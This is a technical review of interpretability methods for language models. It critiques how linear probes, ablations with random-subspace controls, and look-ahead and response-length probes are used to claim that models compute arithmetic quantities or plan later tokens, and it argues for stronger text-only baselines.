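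The lists for those quantities contain only the two operands. Projecting out the operands' subspaces removes whatever varies with either operand alone, but it can leave features that depend on both together. An owned shape is therefore evidence that the model has combined the operands, but not that it has calculated that particular quantity. Merin's operand-only baseline had the same limitation.

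The clearest example is the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J's additions, at layer 20. Projecting out both digits removed 70% of the variance in the sum's coordinates. The ribbon's lead over the baseline still rose from 29,580 to 55,758 nats, so something that depends on both digits together must have remained in the coordinates.

### Random subspaces as a control

The fourth step changes the activations. If the columns of $P$ are a basis for the directions under test, an *ablation* replaces the part of activation $h$ in those directions with its average $\bar h$, and a patch replaces it with the part from another problem's activation $\tilde h$:

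$$h \mapsto h - PP^\top(h - \bar h), \qquad h \mapsto h + PP^\top(\tilde h - h).$$

Kumar and colleagues do this for the whole probe subspace and for the directions the shape occupies (at most five). They repeat each intervention with five random subspaces of the same dimension and subtract the average effect. A shape counts as *causally active* if ablating it changes the correct answer's logit, its raw score in the output layer, by at least 0.5 more than the random ablations do.

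On average, ablating the probe subspace lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, and ablating only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7. Owned and inherited shapes were active about equally often, 41% and 42% of the time. Because so many subspaces overlap, ablating one quantity's subspace may lower accuracy by also removing information about another quantity.

Of the 1,330 cells, 46 passed all four tests, which included a stricter test of the shape. These 46 cells come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity, because the same combination can pass under more than one treatment. About 32% of the cells passed the stricter shape test, 19% were owned and 42% were active. If these results were independent, about 33 cells would meet all three conditions by chance, so a total as small as 46 is not very surprising.

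Comparing layers better shows the difference between information a probe can decode and information the model uses. Probes could decode the main quantities, such as operands, carries and answer digits, in 179 of 180 cells, including nearly all of those at layer 4. Yet ablating these quantities at layer 4 changed accuracy by less than two points in every model and task. For addition in GPT-J, the same ablation at layer 14 lowered accuracy by 53 points. The equals-sign position can attend to the operands again in later layers, which would explain why removing an early copy has so little effect.

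A random control is necessary because some arbitrary interventions succeed surprisingly often. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested whether replacing part of an activation could switch Qwen2.5-3B's answer to an alternative value. Replacing the part along the difference between two group means scored 0.583, the same as using a random direction. Without the random control, that score could have been mistaken for partial success. Using a learned four-dimensional subspace gave full control of the answer.

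However, a random five-dimensional subspace contains on average only 5/4,096, or 0.12%, of an activation's variance. Group means differ along a probe subspace by construction, so ablating it usually changes the activation far more than ablating a random one. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their control matches the dimension but not the variance. Ablating the subspace of an unrelated quantity with similar variance would be a stricter comparison. Five draws also give a poor estimate of how much the control varies. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compared attention heads in GPT-2 small with 1,000 matched draws, on held-out data.

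It is also useful to check whether an ablation causes damage only where it should. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model tracks the number of characters in a line. Ablating the subspace for this count had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. The baseline was again a random subspace of the same size, but the concentration on line breaks is more informative because general damage would have affected other tokens too.

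### Patches that create their own pathway

Random subspaces also can't rule out what Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion: a patch that changes the output as predicted, but through a route that the model doesn't normally use. They give an example with three hidden units. The network turns an input $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs

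$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x .$$

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always zero. Now take the value from another input $x'$ and patch it in along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which ignores the third unit entirely. The hidden units become

$$\Big(\tfrac{x+x'}{2},\ \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\ x\Big),$$

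and the output is $2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$. The patch appears to have found where the network stores its input. In fact it used the variation in the first unit to switch on the second. Ablation has the same flaw: replacing the value along this direction with its average makes the output constant. In a large model, random directions would almost never combine two such parts by accident, so this patch would easily beat a random control.

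Makelov and colleagues found a similar case inside a feed-forward module of GPT-2 small. The model completed sentences in which two named people go somewhere and one hands the other something, so the correct ending is the recipient's name. Patching one direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching the whole module slightly increased the preference.

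Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can also reject genuine directions. In the three-unit network, removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction eliminates 80% of its effect, even though this is the direction that carries the signal. They also note that the patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. The first objection shows that the test is unreliable as a general rule, but not that a successful patch proves the model normally uses the direction.

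The problem probably affects Kumar and colleagues less than the mismatch in variance does. They intervened on the full activation that one layer passes to the next, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. No direction in that activation was disconnected from everything downstream, and a direction that Makelov and colleagues found there kept nearly all of its effect in the same test.

### Erasing a quantity

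Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already used concept removal in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the activations onto the probe's null space, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than the majority baseline. They then ran BERT's word prediction on the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

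Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly (the words were visible in the input):

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
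| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 59%, but removing that information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, although six properties are too few to establish much. The top row shows a weakness of the method, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves almost nothing, and the random control collapses too. The 12-tag result is much more convincing.

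Projection can also remove information correlated with the labels. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 tags but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so projecting out the dependency labels had also removed other information.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, applied the method to a small transformer they trained to add seven-bit binary numbers. At the third decoder layer, a linear regression predicted the sum with a typical error of 0.28. When they removed the directions the regression used, in two rounds, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 0.13%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 100%.

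This is strong evidence that the network uses those directions, but it doesn't show that the network has already added the numbers. Suppose the activation contains only the operands, as $h = a\,u + b\,v$, with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular and of length 1. The probe for the sum uses the direction $u + v$, and projecting it out leaves

$$h^{\perp} = \tfrac{a-b}{2}\,(u - v).$$

Only the difference remains, so later layers can no longer add the operands. Accuracy would therefore collapse even if the model had not yet added them.

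### Different operands, same result

To separate inputs from results, one has to change the inputs while keeping the result the same. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, did this with pairs such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which both equal 32. They ran a model on one problem, saved the output of one attention or feed-forward module at one position, and inserted it while the model worked on the other. This patch should have an effect if the module encodes the operands, because its output then differs between the two problems, but should change nothing if the module encodes only the result.

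Stolfo and colleagues first patched between problems with different results. In GPT-J, the feed-forward modules in the second half of the network, at the last token, accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all feed-forward modules. When the two problems had the same result, that share fell to 4.4%. It also fell in Pythia 2.8B, from 43.2% to 5.8%, and in LLaMA 7B, from 36.1% to 7.5%. They conclude that attention carries the operands to the last token and that these late modules then produce the result.

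Part of the drop may come from their measure of effect. If $r$ is the result of the problem that supplies the patch, $r'$ the result of the other, and $\mathbb P$ and $\mathbb P^*$ the model's probabilities before and after patching, the effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac12\left[\frac{\mathbb P^*(r)-\mathbb P(r)}{\mathbb P(r)} + \frac{\mathbb P(r')-\mathbb P^*(r')}{\mathbb P^*(r')}\right].$$

When $r = r'$, this becomes $(x-1)^2/2x$, where $x$ is the factor by which the probability changes. Squaring shrinks small effects far more than large ones. A module that changes probabilities by a factor of 1.2 scores 0.2 when the results differ and 0.017 when they are equal. A module that changes them by a factor of 3 scores 2 and 0.67. Stolfo and colleagues calculate shares by adding up $\log(\mathrm{IE}+1)$, so the weaker module's share would fall from 14% to 3% even though both patches were as disruptive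 as before.

Two other findings depend less on the formula. The feed-forward modules with the largest effect at the last token were in layers 19 and 20 when the results differed, but in layers 14 to 18 when they were equal. Rescaling alone would tend to preserve the modules' ranking, so it probably doesn't explain this shift. When GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt, the late modules' share was 8.7%, so producing a number doesn't by itself involve them as heavily as arithmetic does.

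The same idea could test the last digit in 23 × 17 = 391. The product 31 × 11 = 341 also ends in 1, but its partial product is 1 instead of 21 and its carry is 0 instead of 2. If the probe subspace for the last digit contains only that digit, patching it from this problem should leave the answer at 391. Kumar and colleagues took patches only from problems with a different value of the quantity, and measured whether the other problem's full answer became more likely. For a patch from 24 × 13, that answer is 312, but a model that received only the new last digit should answer 392.

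## Later words in a text and how far ahead they can be read

Even if a probe can predict a word several tokens before a model writes it, the model may not have planned the word.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a specific later word or concept, and it must also shape the preceding text to fit that word or concept. The paper's simplest example is the choice between "a" and "an". A model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, so it needs some representation of "accountant" one token early. In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability grew with model size.

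Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned a similar definition into a test. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. They looked for features that point towards a token the model will write later, subtracted them at an earlier position, and let the model continue. They count the model as planning only if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token disappears.

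In one case studied by Nainani and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by the second element, which has index 1. Before the model wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature already pointed to the "1" that would come eight tokens later. Without that feature, the model closed the bracket and never wrote the "1". On other programming tasks, features for a later token mattered only immediately before the model wrote it, a pattern they call improvisation.

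A look-ahead probe tests whether a later word is decodable, not whether either of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions holds. A later word can be decodable even if the model has no plan.

### Predictable text and greedy decoding

Probes can predict later words partly because text is predictable. A recipe that has just listed flour, butter and sugar will probably mention an oven. A probe on any activation that summarises the recipe well will therefore predict "oven" better than chance, even if the model has not yet selected the word.

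Many experiments use greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable token. The whole response is then a fixed function of the prompt. Since activations in principle identify the prompt, as Pimentel and colleagues argued, they also determine the response's tenth word, its length and its number of commas. A perfect probe could find all of these by rerunning the model. Every attribute of a greedy response is therefore decodable in principle, so only the ease of decoding it is informative.

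Random sampling limits how accurately a probe can predict a later token. If a model will write "cat" with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.4, no probe can be right more than 60% of the time before the token is sampled.

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for 60 random guesses of people's heights, in 69 runs with different starting heights. They used greedy decoding to "maximize the planning behavior". At each comma, a linear regression predicted the third number ahead. R² rose through the sequence, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models increasingly stick to a plan.

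Overfitting and repetition are simpler explanations. With only 69 examples for more than 3,500 inputs, R² means little unless it is measured on held-out runs, and Yan and colleagues don't mention any. Greedy decoding tends to make models repeat themselves. If a run settles into a cycle such as 175, 168, 182, the third number ahead is the same as the one the model has just written. A regression on the last few numbers would show how much of the R² this repetition explains.

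### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways an activation could come to help with later words. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something now that is useful only at later positions. With *breadcrumbs*, it computes only what helps with the next token, and the same features happen to help later on.

They separated the two by changing how the model learns. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ the model's weights as it applies them at position $i$. Ordinary training follows the gradient

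$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j .$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward the computation at position $i$ for reducing errors at later positions $j$. *Myopic* training deletes these terms, so it doesn't reward pre-caching. The resulting model can still read its earlier activations, but it never learns to prepare them for later use. The *myopia gap* is the difference in error between this model and an ordinarily trained one, and it measures how much pre-caching helps.

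Wu and colleagues first built a task that requires pre-caching. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n .$$

The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is not useful at position $n$. But a small network can hardly compute ten sines at once when the switch comes on, so it does better to compute each one in advance. With $p = 0.3$, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Even with $p = 0.01$, when a given sine has a 90% chance of never being used later, the ordinary model's error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10.

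Linear probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ in the ordinary model after its first layer. This is unusually good evidence that the model computed it, because $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ have almost no linear relationship, so the operand-only baseline is practically zero by design.

Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small from scratch:

| Model | Error on held-out text (cross-entropy) |
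|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the error by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs provide about 94% of the benefit. A further test used a model trained only to predict the next token while reading the ordinary model's earlier activations. Its error was 3.26, so helping later positions makes the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next token.

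For Pythia models, the gap grew with size up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Today's models are far larger, and the training sequences had only 64 tokens, so these experiments can't show how much large models pre-cache over longer distances.

The myopic GPT-2 shows why look-ahead probes are hard to interpret. It uses context almost as well as the ordinary model, so its activations probably predict later words almost as well, even though its training didn't reward preparing for them. A probe on a myopic copy of the model being studied would be an excellent baseline, but it requires training a second model.

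A model can also pre-cache without planning, since storing a sine for later doesn't change what it writes in the meantime. Conversely, a myopic model could learn to plan for "accountant" in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because the later word helps it choose between "a" and "an" now.

### Several tokens from one activation

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, were among the first to decode later tokens from a single activation. In one of their examples, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they tried to decode "York" from the activation at "in". One type of linear probe predicted the token directly. Another predicted the final-layer activation one position later, which GPT-J's output layer then turned into a token.

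Their most successful method wasn't a linear probe. They transplanted the activation into a second run of GPT-J, behind ten trained vectors that took the place of a prompt, and let the model continue. For the token after next, the accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned prompt | over 48% |
| Linear probes, layer 14 | about 25% |
| Bigram baseline | 20.1% |

A bigram model predicts each token from the one before it, using counts of word pairs. It can predict "York" after "New" because the pair occurs often, but it can't use an earlier mention of Madison Square Garden. The linear probes beat it by only about five points at layer 14, where the learned prompt worked best.

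The learned prompt's lead is harder to interpret. When the second run had to predict "York", Pal and colleagues also gave it the actual token "New", and for later tokens they gave it all the tokens in between. GPT-J can often continue from those tokens without the transplanted activation. Training the same prompt with an activation from an unrelated text could show how much the original activation adds.

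The test set is also skewed towards predictable text, because it includes only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. The method's accuracy rose from 26% where the model was least confident to 95% where it was most confident. A method that mostly found continuations obvious from the context would show the same pattern.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied a linear version of the method to the choice between "a" and "an". Just before the article, the probe's top five predictions in late layers included the word after the article about 90% of the time, far more often than at matched random positions. The experiment included only cases where the model predicted both the article and the word after it, so 90% is not typical of ordinary text. The comparison with random positions is more informative, and it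 fits the idea that models compute the word after the article early when the choice of article depends on it.

### A synthetic grammar and compressed codes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied look-ahead in small models that they trained themselves. One model learned an artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into two or three others according to randomly chosen rules. They trained a separate two-layer neural probe for each distance ahead. Each probe took the activations from every layer and every position in the first part of a sentence as input.

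The probes decisively beat random guessing only for the next token. Probes that predicted the model's final-layer activations at later positions had similar errors at every distance, a result Ustaomeroglu and colleagues consider inconclusive.

They add that linear probes could not have done better, since a linear probe is a special case of a two-layer one. That is true of the best possible weights, but these probes had up to about 590,000 inputs, and with limited data a flexible probe can do worse on held-out examples than a well-penalised linear one.

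The token result also lacks a ceiling. Because the grammar is known, one could calculate how well the start of a sentence predicts the token five steps later. If the random rules make that token almost unpredictable, a score near chance doesn't show that the model fails to look ahead.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues blame probing itself, arguing that scores for different targets are not comparable. In a version of their example with whole numbers, $X$ is a random number from 1 to 10. The target $Y_1$ is always 0, and $Y_2$ equals $X$ half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that receives $X$ predicts $Y_1$ perfectly, while its best mean squared error on $Y_2$ is 9.6. Yet $X$ carries no information about $Y_1$ and 1.66 bits about $Y_2$.

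The example is a good reason not to compare raw errors, but a baseline for each target solves the problem. Always guessing 0 also predicts $Y_1$ perfectly, so the probe adds nothing there, while on $Y_2$ the probe reaches an R² of 0.18. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead divided all their regression errors by the largest one. The similar errors could therefore mean the probes did equally well at every distance or equally badly. Dividing each error by the variance of its own target would have shown which was true.

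Their alternative avoids supervised probes. They train one autoencoder to compress all the activations from the prompt into one of 256 codes, and another to compress a later final-layer activation into one of 64. Then they count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information from these counts.

In the grammar, this fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the second task, the prompt lists the connections of a small network in random order, and the model has to write a path from node 1 to node 2. In the short version, where the path has two nodes in between, the prompt codes carried more information about the second of these nodes than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

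The prompt could explain this pattern more simply. In these networks, exactly two nodes connect to the goal, while at least four connect to the start. Looking up the goal in the list narrows the second node to two candidates without a search through the network. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also mention that the last node is less uncertain. Measuring the mutual information between the prompt's text and each node would show how much of the pattern this explains.

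They tested the method on artificial data with a known amount of mutual information, and it ranked the cases correctly with every number of codes they tried. Comparisons between distances are also fair in one respect, since the compression of the prompt stays the same. But the method has limits of its own:

- Compression can only lose information. The autoencoder keeps what helps it reconstruct the activations, and a plan may account for little of their variance. In the short path task, the reconstruction error was 0.75. If that is relative to the standard deviation, the codes preserve only about 44% of the variance.
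- The targets still differ in how much they vary. A path always starts with node 1, so the mutual information with that token is zero even if the model anticipates it perfectly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues left the fixed first and last nodes out of their analysis.
- Small samples inflate the estimate. With 256 and 64 codes, 100,000 examples would show about 0.12 bits between completely unrelated activations. Their formula gives this bias the wrong sign, though their samples were probably large enough for it not to matter.
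- Predictable text creates mutual information just as a plan does. They describe the measure as comparative and don't treat it as a direct measure of planning.

### Twelve reasoning tasks

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested how far ahead they could read from positions within a chain of thought. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the test tasks with reinforcement learning. The 12 tasks ranged from general knowledge to mathematics and logic puzzles, with up to 4,000 training and 500 test problems each.

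Their probe, Tele-Lens, is not linear. For an activation $h$ and a distance $\delta$ it computes

$$\tilde h = \mathrm{GeLU}\big((h + e_\delta)A\big)B ,$$

where $e_\delta$ is a learned vector for that distance, GeLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ squeeze the activation through 256 dimensions. The model's own output layer then turns $\tilde h$ into token probabilities. Separate versions of the probe predicted the final answer and the length of the reasoning.

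Upcoming tokens were easiest to read from the specially trained model. For each of the next two tokens, the probe's top five predictions included the correct one more than half the time, and accuracy generally declined up to the eighth token. It declined most on knowledge questions and least on tasks such as counting digits, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Qwen3-32B's scores were much lower. Xu and colleagues conclude that models have a "myopic" horizon.

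No baseline using word frequency or recent words is described for these look-ahead scores. Top-five accuracy needs one because always guessing the five most common tokens would be right roughly a fifth of the time on ordinary English text. The better results on counting tasks could also come from the repetitive wording, which a predictor given only the last few words could exploit.

The final-answer probes have clearer baselines. In the Parity task, the model has to say whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times, so random guessing scores 50%. This is the average probability that the probe gave the correct answer after each of the last digits:

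| Digits still to count | 7B model trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The prompt determines the answer from the start, so the maximum possible probe accuracy is 100% at every position. A score at chance is therefore much more informative here than in the artificial grammar, because it shows that the answer wasn't available in a form this fairly flexible probe could learn to extract. The models' own accuracy was also close to chance when they had to answer without reasoning.

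On knowledge questions, the probes did better than chance from the first few tokens of the chain, but generally worse than the model's own direct answers. Predictions of reasoning length were unreliable except on two tasks where the length follows from the size of the input.

These results agree with the short horizon in the artificial grammar and are compatible with the path-finding results. In Xu and colleagues' Cycle task, which asks whether two nodes of a network are connected, the answer became decodable only once the model had written out a complete path or cycle. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found information about later nodes before their model had written anything, but a prompt can reveal which nodes lie next to the goal without making it easy to tell whether a path exists. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had also trained their model on 16 million examples of path-finding alone, with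 paths of at most six nodes.

The scores from *Future Lens* are not comparable with these because Pal and colleagues counted only the top guess and gave their best method the tokens in between.

### Which baseline for which distance

Different shortcuts work at different distances, so a look-ahead probe needs different baselines:

| Distance | How a probe could succeed without a plan | Baseline |
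|---|---|---|
| The next token | It copies the model's output | The model's own prediction, as a ceiling |
| Two or three tokens | Set phrases and common word pairs | A predictor that sees the recent words |
| About four to ten tokens | Common words, repetitive formats | Word frequency, and a separate text model |
| A sentence or more | Topic, and instructions in the prompt | A separate text model |

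A baseline that predicts a later token from recent words should receive all the information the probe receives, including any tokens between the probed position and the target. The activation at the end of the prompt also encodes the model's prediction for the next token, so a bigram baseline for the token after next should receive that prediction too.

A word-frequency baseline is the minimum comparison for probes at longer distances, and some probes fail to beat it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, in a test on general text, linear probes for the eighth token ahead did no better than a baseline based on how often each token occurs. Beating this baseline shows only that the activation carries some information about the context.

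The strictest comparison uses a second language model given the same context. A researcher could fit the same kind of probe to the second model's activations, using the words the first model wrote as labels. If both probes do equally well, the context explains the score. If the probe on the first model does better, that model's activations may contain information about its own word choices that can't be inferred from the text. The second model should be about as capable as the first, because a probe on a weaker model could score lower just because that model represents the context less well.

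## The length of a response before it is written

People can often guess the length of a response from the prompt. A question about the capital of France will get a shorter answer than a request to explain the causes of the First World War. A probe that predicts length from activations at the end of the prompt therefore needs a strong text-only baseline before its score can count as evidence of planning.

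*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains such probes for length and five other properties of the coming response. The probes did better than chance, and the paper concludes that models plan at least part of a response while reading the prompt.

### Six properties and eight models

| Property | Label | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens | Chat requests (UltraChat, AlpacaEval) |
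| Reasoning steps | Number of steps, up to 8 | Maths problems (GSM8K, MATH) |
| Story character | One of four animals | Story openings (TinyStories, ROCStories) |
| Multiple-choice answer | A to E, given after an explanation | Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA) |
| Answer confidence | Whether the answer is right | Medical and science exams (MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge) |
| Factual consistency | Whether the model's verdict on a statement is right | Statements of fact (CREAK, FEVER) |

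Dong and colleagues used four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their four base models, all with greedy decoding. They scored predictions of length and reasoning steps with correlation coefficients, and predictions of the other four properties with F1 scores, which they compared with random guessing. Because they balanced the classes, the random baseline is also the majority baseline.

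They also tested each probe on a second dataset for the same task. The four classification probes stayed above random guessing there. For length, the Pearson correlations between predicted and actual values, which Dong and colleagues print for each model, fell sharply:

| Model | UltraChat, same dataset | AlpacaEval, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.58 |
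| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.57 |

The base models scored between 0.36 and 0.52 on UltraChat and between 0.22 and 0.35 on AlpacaEval. For reasoning steps, Llama-2-7B-Chat's correlation was 0.65 on GSM8K but only 0.12 on MATH.

A correlation $r$ can make a probe's predictions seem more accurate than they are. Even after the best linear rescaling of the predictions, the root-mean-square error is still $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times that of always guessing the mean, which is 53% for $r = 0.85$ and 82% for $r = 0.57$. Correlation also ignores scale and offset, so a probe that predicted twice the true length for every AlpacaEval response would have a correlation of 1.

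### What the correlations could come from

Dong and colleagues ran no text-only baseline for any of the six properties. They didn't try to predict length from the number of words in the prompt, from the words themselves, or with a separate text model. They also ran no control task and tested no untrained model. Their closest comparison was asking the models to estimate the length of their own answers. These estimates were far worse than the probes' predictions, but only the probes had learned from labelled examples of real lengths.

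They guarded against what they call first-token shortcuts. If a model answers yes-or-no questions in French or English, a probe can tell "oui" from "yes" by detecting the language, even if the model hasn't planned its answer. They therefore required that the first token of the response not reveal the property being probed, for example by having models explain before choosing an answer. A probe could still use clues in the prompt.

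Such clues could easily produce the correlations in the table. Suppose half of the prompts ask for a quick answer and half for an essay, with average lengths of 150 and 450 tokens and a standard deviation of 90 within each half. A predictor that can tell only the two kinds of prompt apart has a correlation of

$$r = \frac{150}{\sqrt{150^2 + 90^2}} \approx 0.86 .$$

Probing for story characters has the same problem, because a frog is more likely to appear later in a story that opens beside a pond than in one that opens in a kitchen.

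The way the dataset was built raises a further doubt. Dong and colleagues added examples by cutting responses off a few tokens before the property became visible, such as just before the end, and recording activations at the cut. It is unclear how many test items were made this way. If half were, and full responses averaged 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 150, a probe that could only distinguish the start of a response from its end would reach a correlation of about 0.8.

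These extra examples may also explain why the probes' accuracy changed over the course of a response. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy was high at the start, lower in the middle and high again near the end, which they interpret as a global plan, then local writing, then refinement. But the training examples came from the start of responses and from just before the property appeared, so the probes should do best in those places anyway.

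### Picking the best of 352 probes

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. Dong and colleagues tried 11 sizes for that hidden layer at every layer of the language model, which makes 352 combinations for a 32-layer model, and reported the test score of the best combination.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates it. Suppose $m$ probes are equally good, and the test measures each score with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation $s$. The highest of the $m$ scores will on average exceed the true one by $c_m s$, where $c_m$ is about 2.1 for 32 probes and 2.9 for 352. With 200 test items, this gives:

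| True score of every probe | Noise $s$ | Best of 32 | Best of 352 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of 25% on four classes | 3.1 points | 31% | 34% |
| Correlation of 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The effect can make a null result look weakly positive, but it is too small to raise a weak correlation to 0.85. It is even smaller in practice because neighbouring layers make similar errors on the same items.

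Choosing the layer and size on separate data removes this bias. Dong and colleagues split their data 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets. If they chose both on the validation set, as the split suggests, their test scores don't have this bias.

### When the prompt states the length

*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme example of a study without a text-only baseline. The researchers trained models to follow instructions such as "write 300 words". To test whether the training had improved planning, they used ridge regression to predict response length from the activation at the first generated token. The correlation between predicted and actual length was highest for the model trained with their method, and they describe this as planning capability.

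The 100 prompts came from a benchmark that states the target length, here between 128 and 512 words. A probe can predict the response length just by decoding that number, so the obvious baseline is to predict it from the requested length alone. As training improves instruction following, the requested length becomes a better predictor of the actual length, so the correlation should rise even if planning does not change. Zhang and colleagues argue that using the actual length as the label avoids testing the model's understanding of the instruction, but the two lengths are nearly the same in a model that follows instructions well.

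Difficulty plays a similar role in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, where Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that write a long chain of thought before answering. A linear regression on the activation at the marker that opens the reasoning predicted the number of reasoning tokens on MATH, a set of competition problems, with correlations above 0.8. They conclude that the models plan the amount of reasoning in advance. But models reason longer on harder problems, so a probe that recognised hard problems would also predict length. MATH grades its problems in five levels of difficulty, and the correlation within one level would show how much the probe predicts beyond the difficulty grade.

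### Text features and repeated samples

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, ran a text-only baseline and estimated the best score any predictor could reach. They studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets, with additional tests on two Qwen3 models. The most complete comparison is for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They trained a linear probe on about 7,500 questions and used it to predict the response length for about 1,300 others. The probe's input was the activations of all layers at the end of the prompt, so they did not have to pick a best layer.

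The text-only baseline was a ridge regression on prompt length and TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give rarer words more weight.

To find the best possible score, Merzouk and colleagues used the fact that the model picks its tokens at random. The same question gets responses of different lengths, although the activation at the end of the prompt is the same each time. The best prediction for a question $x$ is the median $m(x)$ of its possible lengths $T$, and the remaining error is

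$$\mathbb E\,\big|\,T - m(x)\,\big| .$$

No predictor that has only the prompt can do better on average. With greedy decoding, which Dong and colleagues used, this floor would be zero because the prompt determines the response.

The researchers estimated the floor from ten responses per question. Comparing each response with the median of the other nine slightly overestimates the error, because a median of nine responses is imprecise. Comparing it with the median of all ten slightly underestimates the error, because the response itself pulls the median towards it.

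| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Median length of all responses | 58.7 |
| Prompt length | 52.4 |
| Word features | 52.0 |
| Prompt length and word features | 50.5 |
| Linear probe | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other responses to the question | 34.8 |
| Median of all ten responses | 30.0 |

The text features account for half of the probe's improvement on the constant guess:

$$\frac{58.7 - 50.5}{58.7 - 42.3} = \frac{8.2}{16.4} = 50\% .$$

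The probe covers most of the distance from the constant guess to the leave-one-out spread of 34.8:

$$\frac{58.7 - 42.3}{58.7 - 34.8} = \frac{16.4}{23.9} \approx 69\% .$$

The text features cover 34% of the same distance. With the lower estimate of 30.0, the probe's share falls to 57%. If we start from the text features instead of the constant guess, the probe covers about half of the remaining distance to the leave-one-out spread.

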